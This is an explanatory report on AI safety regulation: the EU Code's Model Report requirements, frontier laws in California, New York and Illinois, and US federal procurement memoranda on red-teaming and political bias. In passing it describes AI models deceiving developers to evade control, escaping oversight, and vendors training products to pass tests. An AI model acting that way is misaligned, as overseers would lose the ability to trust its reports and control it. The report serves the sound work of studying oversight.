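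1. **How harm could happen.** The provider develops scenarios and reports what it learned by working through them. In one, a criminal group with little expertise might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it.
2. **The tests.** The provider reports all results relevant to the risk. It describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and where possible compares the scores with those of humans. It also attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office does not see only the provider's favourite examples.
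3. **An estimate of the risk.** The provider estimates both probability and severity. It may use numbers, but a label such as "moderate" is also acceptable. It must compare the risk with protections in place against the risk from the fully elicited model.
4. **Why the risk is acceptable.** A score of 35% is below the threshold of 50%, but the provider must leave a safety margin. If better tools could plausibly add ten points, the remaining margin is only five. The report must explain why that is enough, and describe foreseeable conditions in which the argument would fail, such as giving the model a new hacking tool.
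5. **The protections.** These might include filters and a rule that only vetted users get the strongest cyber functions. The provider explains how well they work and what their limits are. It also describes how it protects the model itself from theft.
6. **Outside findings.** The provider includes any available reports from external evaluators and explains why it chose them. If it used none, it must show that one of the two exceptions applied.
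7. **What comes next.** The provider outlines the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ in what they can do and tend to do.

Other parts of the report cover the model as a whole, including how the provider decided to release it, how the provider intends it to behave, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything). System cards often cover the tests and safeguards, but the random samples and the six-month plan are less familiar.

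If the model later contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must send an initial incident report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers must also update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines their argument for accepting the risk.

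The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. It may allow a provider acting in good faith to delay the report by up to 15 business days, about as long as Google took to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that case, the provider must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The Code contains no exception for models that their providers call experimental.

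A provider has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this for limiting outside scrutiny. A voluntary system card may therefore remain the public's best source, even when regulators in Brussels have a far more detailed report.

Under the Code, if a model's risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has taken further measures and assessed the model again. However, the provider sets its own risk tiers. Setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to adjust its tolerance just before a release. CSET argues that it prevents this, but the Code lets a provider update its framework if it records and explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

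### The effect on companies' frameworks

The two 2025 versions of METR's sample framework, written for an imaginary developer, show how much work the Code leaves to companies. The Code requires lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" during a model's development. The November version suggests running them after every doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools or giving new teams access to it. That version also marks which passages come from the Code or the Act, which from California law, and which from neither. The August version includes the cyber tier, with a warning that the Code does not prescribe it and that the suggested protections may not be sufficient.

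The November version begins with a disclaimer that METR does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy it and have a framework with roughly the right structure without solving any of the difficult problems, such as where to set the thresholds.

Companies' frameworks have adopted the Code's headings. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, uses the four compulsory risks. For each of these risks, the Code also requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A provider may use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four, so it does not seem to meet the Code on this point unless the unredacted version sent to the AI Office contains them.

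### Is the Code too burdensome?

Lawyers and companies have complained about the amount of work. Latham & Watkins warn of significant administrative effort, and of detailed requirements for compliance and audit structures that may conflict with how companies already divide responsibilities. For example, the chapter specifies which levels of management should oversee risk, own it, monitor it and provide assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets only that commitment and includes a detailed checklist, which lends some support to the complaint that the original text was hard to apply.

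The drafters' main reply is that the chapter should apply to very few companies. The chairs wrote it assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider other criteria, or give companies a quick way to show that their model is not at the frontier. The text also lets smaller companies send less detailed reports, allows one report to cover several related models, and does not require providers to repeat assessments that are still valid.

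This is a good answer for small developers if the Commission follows the advice, but it does less for the largest companies, which the drafters did intend to burden. CSET judged the chapter much more rigorous than existing practice and cited a finding that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Some lawmakers think EU rules do not demand enough. In May 2026, Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reported their concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

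### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider up to the same maximum for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

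The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One set, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered those summaries and copyright. The other, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after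 release. If Mondaq's account is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about safety testing. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

These requests are a preliminary step and do not imply that a company has broken the law. They followed that summer's testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI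 and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or recalled any model under these rules.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It is less clear whether the office can check what providers send. Forty of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When the chairs published the Code, they had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. Reading a Model Report properly means checking test designs, samples and safety margins for at least four risks, and the largest providers now release new models every few weeks.

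## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU code specifies which risks providers must assess and how rigorous the tests must be. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define the harm but require each developer to write, publish and follow its own method for assessing it. California was the first of the three, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025.

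The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

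- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's list is narrower than it looks. The second item does not seem to apply if a criminal gang closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, although the EU would count the same attack as cyber offence. The list also omits bias and the manipulation of public opinion, so OpenAI's compliance document has a heading for manipulation because of the EU code rather than California law.

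The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a large general-purpose model). Uplift studies similarly compare a model's help with what web search provides. A developer could rely on this exclusion if a library book contained the same instructions, but not if the only other source were a competitor's chatbot.

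### What a developer must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

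The developer must also publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to give some basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of four things:

1. their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework;
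2. the results;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
4. any other steps they took to follow the framework.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. The timing rule would have made Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card harder to defend. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so calling a release experimental would not exempt it if the public was simply using it.

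A developer that used no outside evaluator can meet the requirement for the third summary by saying so, whereas the EU code requires external evaluation unless an exception applies.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but do not have to send it to the state. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

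Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5.5 easily cover the four summaries the statute requires. They include chemical and biological assessments, the results of those assessments, outside testing by METR, and an updated argument about overall risk, which Anthropic can cite as a further step under its framework. Much of the rest of the system card, including the model welfare section and the interpretability checks, goes beyond the statute's list. Anthropic could omit those parts and still comply with the reporting rule, provided its own framework did not promise them.

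### How far two compliant reports can differ

SB 53 does not prescribe any test. Suppose that two large developers release models that are equally good at biology, and report as follows.

| Required summary | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Two-day comparison with an older model on biology benchmarks | Four-month trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model |
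| Result | No better than the older model, and below a threshold of "can design a new pathogen" | Novices complete twice as many steps with the model, which is above a threshold of "significantly helps a novice" |
| Outside evaluators | None | Two laboratories, which ran the trial |
| Other steps | Management reviewed the scores and approved the release | The company added filters, had experts attack them, and then approved the release |

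Both reports can comply. Developer B's report makes its model look more dangerous, although the two models are equally capable and B has done far more to find and reduce the risk.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, includes the clause that lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow one's own framework. The state can therefore sue a company for skipping a trial that its framework promised for its next model, but not for skipping one it never promised. The law makes voluntary frameworks enforceable for the first time, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the act counts as large.

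Enforcement also depends on the state finding out about violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) predicted that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But all but one of the act's categories of incident apply only after death, injury or catastrophic harm has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

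California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, both much broader than SB 53. One allegation is that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also cover such a claim. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office says it still does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

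### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed the 10^26 threshold. During negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, lawmakers replaced much of the act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

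The main difference may be administrative. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the act lets a new state office make rules. Davis Polk, a law firm, adds that the office will sit within the Department of Financial Services and enforce some provisions itself, alongside the attorney general. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions in that state's act, once a year. If the New York office's rulemaking power covers the content of risk assessments, officials there could ask for more detail than Developer A gave, without needing new legislation.

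### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the same core template as the California and New York laws. A system card can again serve as the transparency report. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

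Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. Sources differ on when the act itself takes effect. Carahsoft gives 1 January 2027, while Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers had moved the date to 2028, though that is probably the start date for the audits.

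MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists three questions for the auditor: whether the company is complying with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. Cooley (2026), another law firm, similarly says the audits make companies demonstrate that their processes are "actually operating as intended". The White House accord sets almost the same standard for its external auditors.

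The audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Developer A would pass if an auditor confirmed that it ran its two-day comparison, recorded the scores correctly and sent them to the right managers. The question about gaps allows some criticism of the tests themselves, but it more naturally refers to gaps between what the company promised in its framework and what it does.

An audit of adherence is still useful because, under SB 53, the public mostly has to take the company's word that it followed its framework. The Illinois law gives an outside auditor access to check and requires the company to publish a summary. How much readers can trust that summary will depend on the auditor, whom the developer hires. Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits, and Doug Fiefia, one of the lawmakers, said they were looking at how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies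 choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### California's rules for auditors

California does not require an audit, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills about potential auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

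The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the scheme as voluntary. It starts on 1 January under the state's Government Operations Agency, which will set requirements for the verifiers, including what expertise they need.

An earlier draft of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards and criteria for assessing models, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set of standards would have covered minimum legal compliance, and a more demanding set would have covered systems that substantially exceed it. McNerney's office does not mention a commission in its account of the final law. California may therefore have well-qualified auditors before it has shared standards for them to apply, unless the agency develops some through its requirements for verifiers.

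### Attempts to override the state laws

No federal measure appears to have overridden any of the three frontier laws. The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

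Trahan changed course after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November she released an outline under which the federal law would override state laws only if they are less protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

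Under such a rule, the Illinois audit requirement would remain in force only if it protected people better than the federal version. It might not, because the June draft behind the bill called for audits by licensed auditors every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 already requires state officials to designate federal audit requirements that are equivalent or stricter, so that companies can comply with those instead (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

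The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. It will incorporate the work of an existing AI task force and coordinate the department's civil litigation on the subject, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53, but a suit could have an effect even without a judgment. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

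### Whether developers should set their own examination

The argument for leaving the evaluation method open is that nobody yet knows the right one. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Evaluation methods have changed enough since 2023 to make this plausible. A developer under SB 53 can adopt a better test as soon as one exists, and its framework must explain how it takes national and international standards into account.

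The counterargument is that the developer chooses its own tests, judges the results and can change the tests, with up to 30 days to explain the change. An Illinois auditor will make it harder to cheat on those tests but will not necessarily make them more demanding. Fathom proposes standardising the goal instead of the method. It supports the FRONTIER Act as introduced because the bill would hold developers and their verifiers to one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. That would at least allow a verifier to fail Developer A for choosing a weak test, but somebody would still have to decide what is adequate. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures and against which standards.

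The reply seems stronger on reporting than on the choice of test. California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that companies' reports were too inconsistent, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act standardised the headings but not the details under them. It could have let A and B choose their tests while requiring both to describe them in the kind of detail that the STREAM reporting standard proposes.

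## The White House budget office's rules for buying language models

Congress does not appear to have passed a counterpart to the state laws, but federal agencies can still set conditions for the AI companies they buy from. Many of these conditions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. In 2024, OMB told agencies buying general-purpose AI tools to obtain the vendor's red-teaming results, and suggested nine categories of risk for the tests to cover. In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB mentioned red-teaming as an optional check for biased output.

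### How a memorandum reaches a contract

OMB's memoranda instruct agencies and do not bind companies directly. A company has to comply only when the instructions become terms of a contract that it signs. The current rules on bias in language models took this route:

1. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required OMB to issue guidance.
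2. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known by its number M-26-04, followed on 11 December. It applied to new solicitations (invitations to bid) from then on.
3. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their own purchasing policies.
4. Contracting officers, who sign on an agency's behalf, write the requirements into each solicitation for a language model.
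5. The winning vendor accepts them as terms of the contract, and the agency can enforce them.

The wording can change at the third and fourth steps, because OMB specifies what the terms must address but does not supply a clause. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has drafted one.

### What OMB asked for in 2024

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, dealt mainly with how agencies use AI. If a system could significantly affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to test it in conditions close to real use. If the risks were unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the system.

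OMB's advice on purchasing was less strict. It recommended that agencies obtain adequate documentation, such as model, data and system cards. For generative AI, it encouraged them to require test results in their contracts, including results from red-teaming for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs".

M-24-10 also shows that explainability may have little to do with interpretability. Some agencies already had a legal duty to explain their decisions to the people affected. OMB accepted that an exact explanation of an AI decision might not be technically feasible, and allowed agencies to describe the data, the system's design and the context of the decision instead.

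Six months later, OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) required red-teaming results in one type of contract, for "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI. This means a tool that several parts of an agency would use for purposes too varied to define in advance, such as a chatbot for a whole department's staff. A tool built only to sort benefit claims would not qualify.

Vendors of these tools had to document their tests before and after deployment, their red-teaming results, any relevant tests by third parties, and what they had done about the problems they found. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis for the conclusions and, where practicable, to reproduce the results. OMB also wanted vendors to publish their documentation where feasible.

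Agencies were supposed to add their own categories of risk to those the vendor had tested. OMB suggested nine, taken from a longer list by the National Institute of Standards and Technology:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information;
- confabulation, or false content;
- dangerous or violent recommendations;
- risks to data privacy;
- "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance, emotional entanglement and deceptive behaviour by the system;
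- violations of information security;
- violations of copyright and other intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- toxicity, bias and homogenisation (outputs that become too alike).

The list was uneven. It put copyright next to nerve agents and omitted self-replication, which the 2023 White House commitments had included. It was also only a suggestion, so although a vendor had to hand over its red-teaming results, those results might not cover biology if the agency had not asked for it. OMB used the 2023 executive order's broad definition of red-teaming, which did not settle how adversarial the tests had to be.

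OMB told agencies to compare competing products on safety and trustworthiness as well as cost and performance. It set no pass mark, but a bad result could still lose a vendor the sale. Agencies could count test reports from the US AI Safety Institute towards the requirement, but they still had to ask for more documentation where appropriate. This would have given the institute's tests some influence on purchasing.

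Few contracts can have included these terms. According to AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), an archived copy of the memorandum, most of its provisions applied to solicitations issued at least 180 days after 24 September 2024, which meant from 23 March 2025. OMB replaced the memorandum eleven days later. Contracts involving AI that affected rights or safety had an earlier deadline of 1 December 2024, but many general office tools would not have been in that group.

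### The replacements of April 2025

The Trump administration issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In the announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Biden White House had also presented its purchasing memorandum as a way to promote innovation and competition, so the two administrations disagreed more about how agencies should buy AI than about whether they should.

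M-25-21 kept much of the earlier approach but replaced the separate categories for rights and safety with a single one, "high-impact" AI. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists the practices the memorandum requires for these systems, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes the memorandum as similar to the earlier approach in many elements but more flexible, with more left to each agency.

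The purchasing rules changed more. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) still requires agencies to test products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and requires contracts that let them monitor performance and risks regularly. Agencies that run independent evaluations must use their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see, a sensible precaution against vendors training their products to pass the test. But the memo does not appear to include a request for red-teaming results or a suggested list of harms.

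The rules on disclosure also changed. Under M-24-18, contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a product and what it found. M-25-22 protects an agency's right to disclose the vendor's testing methods "internally", which does not help other customers or the public.

According to AGORA, M-25-22 rescinded its predecessor but applied only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to options to extend existing contracts from the same date. For nearly six months, an agency issuing an ordinary solicitation for a chatbot may therefore have had no purchasing memorandum of this kind to follow.

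### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

M-26-04 adds to M-25-22 instead of replacing it. The administration's stated reason for the new rules is that government language models should produce reliable outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and that this will increase public trust. OMB takes two "Unbiased AI Principles" from the executive order:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
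- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The second principle combines a standard for what the model does with a standard for what its developer intended. A model that leans to one side because of its training text, without anyone at the company wanting it to, may fail the first standard and pass the second. The exception for judgments that users can readily see may also make it fairly easy for developers to comply, since a company could publish the instructions that produce a slant and argue that it has hidden nothing.

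The rules cover every language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. OMB recognises that how much each principle matters depends on the use. In a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for instance, truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality. Models under free open-source licences are exempt, although agencies should check them before use.

### The documents a vendor must supply

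Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for a language model:

1. an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
2. a model card, system card or data card, or some combination of them;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

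OMB describes a card as a developer's document outlining all the essential information about the product. It says cards often include a summary of training, the risks and mitigations the developer has identified, and benchmark scores. It also notes that vendors rarely produce all three types of card. OMB does not require a card to contain any particular test, so a 200-page system card with controlled trials in biology would meet the request, and presumably so would a few pages of benchmark scores.

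M-26-04 does not name any dangerous-capability tests at any level. An agency may still receive results on biological weapons or hacking, because the developer publishes them voluntarily or to comply with California's law. If the developer left those results out of its next card, the agency would have no basis in M-26-04 for requesting them.

More surprisingly, none of the four compulsory items is a bias test. A vendor could win a contract under a memorandum about unbiased AI with a card that does not mention political bias. For results of that kind the agency has to use the optional second tier, "enhanced" transparency, which OMB suggests may be appropriate for models that deal with the public. It covers four subjects:

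- **Training and instructions.** The agency may ask about efforts to make outputs factual, the system prompt, the content filters, and red-teaming for bias. It may also ask about any training outside the United States.
- **Evaluations.** These include the vendor's bias tests and how it ran them, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions.
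- **Controls for the customer.** Examples are adjustable instructions, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources.
- **Changes by intermediaries.** A reseller that adds its own filters or retrains the model should disclose this.

The first heading also covers any change the developer made to comply with regulation by a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, this includes the European Union and California. If a developer added a safeguard against harmful manipulation to satisfy the EU code, a federal buyer could ask about it as a possible source of bias.

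OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. It also acknowledges that a reseller may be unable to answer detailed questions unless the original developer cooperates.

### Enforcement, exemption and expiry

OMB tells agencies they should label the relevant transparency requirements as material to eligibility and payment, meaning that the agency's decision to sign or pay depends on them. This label helps the agency justify ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. One slanted answer would not normally be enough to end the contract, because the vendor first has the chance to fix the problem.

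OMB wants agencies to label the requirements for the two tiers of documents and information as material. An agency that copied only those requirements into its contract could easily act against a vendor that failed to supply a card, but it would have more trouble acting against one that supplied every document and sold a biased model. To cover that case, the agency needs to write the principles themselves into the contract as duties.

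M-26-04 exempts national security systems, which are used for intelligence, military and similar work, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Other policies govern these systems, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. M-26-04 therefore mostly affects civilian and administrative uses. OMB's 2024 list was also for general office tools, and it put chemical and biological information first, even though tests for help with weapons may seem less relevant to such uses.

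The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. If a long contract outlasts it, the vendor would presumably still have to keep the promises in that contract, but agencies would no longer have to ask for the same promises in new ones.

### How the purpose of red-teaming changed

Both 2024 memoranda described red-teaming as a way to look for many kinds of harm. M-24-10 named five types of bad output, and M-24-18 suggested nine categories of risk. Under M-26-04, an agency may ask whether a vendor uses red-teaming to keep checking its model for biased answers. Testers who follow this newer description would be looking for something different.

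Bias was already on the 2024 lists, so OMB narrowed the purpose of red-teaming more than it replaced it. In 2024 OMB was mostly concerned with stereotypes and with systems that worked worse for some groups or languages, while the 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, concentrates on political and ideological bias. Confabulation, also on the earlier lists, is in a sense still covered under truth-seeking. M-26-04 has no equivalent for biological weapons, dangerous advice, privacy or information security.

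M-26-04 also weakens the obligation. M-24-18 required vendors of general-use tools to supply their red-teaming results, whereas under M-26-04 an agency may choose to ask whether and how the vendor uses red-teaming. Many agencies will probably ask only for the four compulsory items.

A possible defence of the change is that a purchasing office is the wrong place to judge whether a model helps people make weapons. Its staff rarely have the expertise, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise letters is unlikely to use it for bioterrorism. Other parts of government are better at this work, and M-26-04 expressly does not affect any general methods that agencies develop for red-teaming AI capabilities. This is a fair argument against making every agency assess biological tests, but a less convincing one against requesting results the developer already has, which would take very little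 effort. It also doesn't explain why all nine categories had to be removed, since several of them, such as privacy and false content, are ordinary concerns for an office that handles citizens' letters.

### What the Energy Department added

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, adds several requirements to the budget office's rules. The office that wants an AI system must normally complete an impact assessment before inviting bids. The assessment covers civil rights, privacy, cybersecurity, bias testing, explainability and human oversight, and is meant to be less extensive for systems with less impact. Bidders must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias.

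The letter also contains a contract clause, which goes further than M-26-04 on several points.

| Subject | OMB's memorandum | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments | By default, the system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| Bias tests | The agency may ask for results | The contractor must run tests and update them periodically, and supply summaries on request |
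| Red-teaming | Optional information about red-teaming for bias | Information on request about red-teaming and adversarial testing before deployment, with no particular risk named |
| Later checks | No fixed schedule | Every year, unless the government specifies otherwise |
| Remedies | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | A correction plan at the contractor's expense, then withheld payment, suspended functions, a mark on the contractor's record or termination |

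The change to neutrality could matter most in a dispute. OMB's rule for developers depends partly on intent, which is hard for a buyer to prove. Under the Department of Energy clause, a contractor can be in breach because of how its system behaves, even if nobody intended it.

The clause is also broader on red-teaming because it names no particular risk. An official could use it to ask what a developer's red team had found about nuclear or biological information. The contractor would have to provide information only if someone at the department asked, and then only enough to describe the testing, not necessarily the full results.

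The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, but not to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department found the policy too complicated to apply to research and development for now, and promised further guidance. The exclusion therefore covers much of the work where the department's knowledge of nuclear and biological risks would be most useful.

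### Whether neutrality can be measured

A government has good reason to want neutral software. If a public benefits chatbot praised one party's policies and disparaged the other's, citizens would be right to complain, just as they would if a civil servant did so. It is difficult to tell whether a model is neutral. OMB gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, but provides no procedure.

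Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model treats both sides of the minimum wage debate alike. The tester writes two prompts that are identical except that one asks for a persuasive essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and the other asks for one against. The tester runs each prompt several times, because a model's answers vary, and graders score the essays for quality and helpfulness without knowing the test's purpose. If the average scores for pair *i* are *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, the gap is *dᵢ* = *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*. The tester repeats this for many topics, always putting the same political side first.

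The average of all the gaps shows whether the model leans one way overall, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If the model favours the left by two points on half the topics and the right by two points on the other half, the average is zero. The average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction, is two, which shows the unevenness. The tester should also compare how often the model refuses each side or adds a warning, since a refusal can be as slanted as a written answer.

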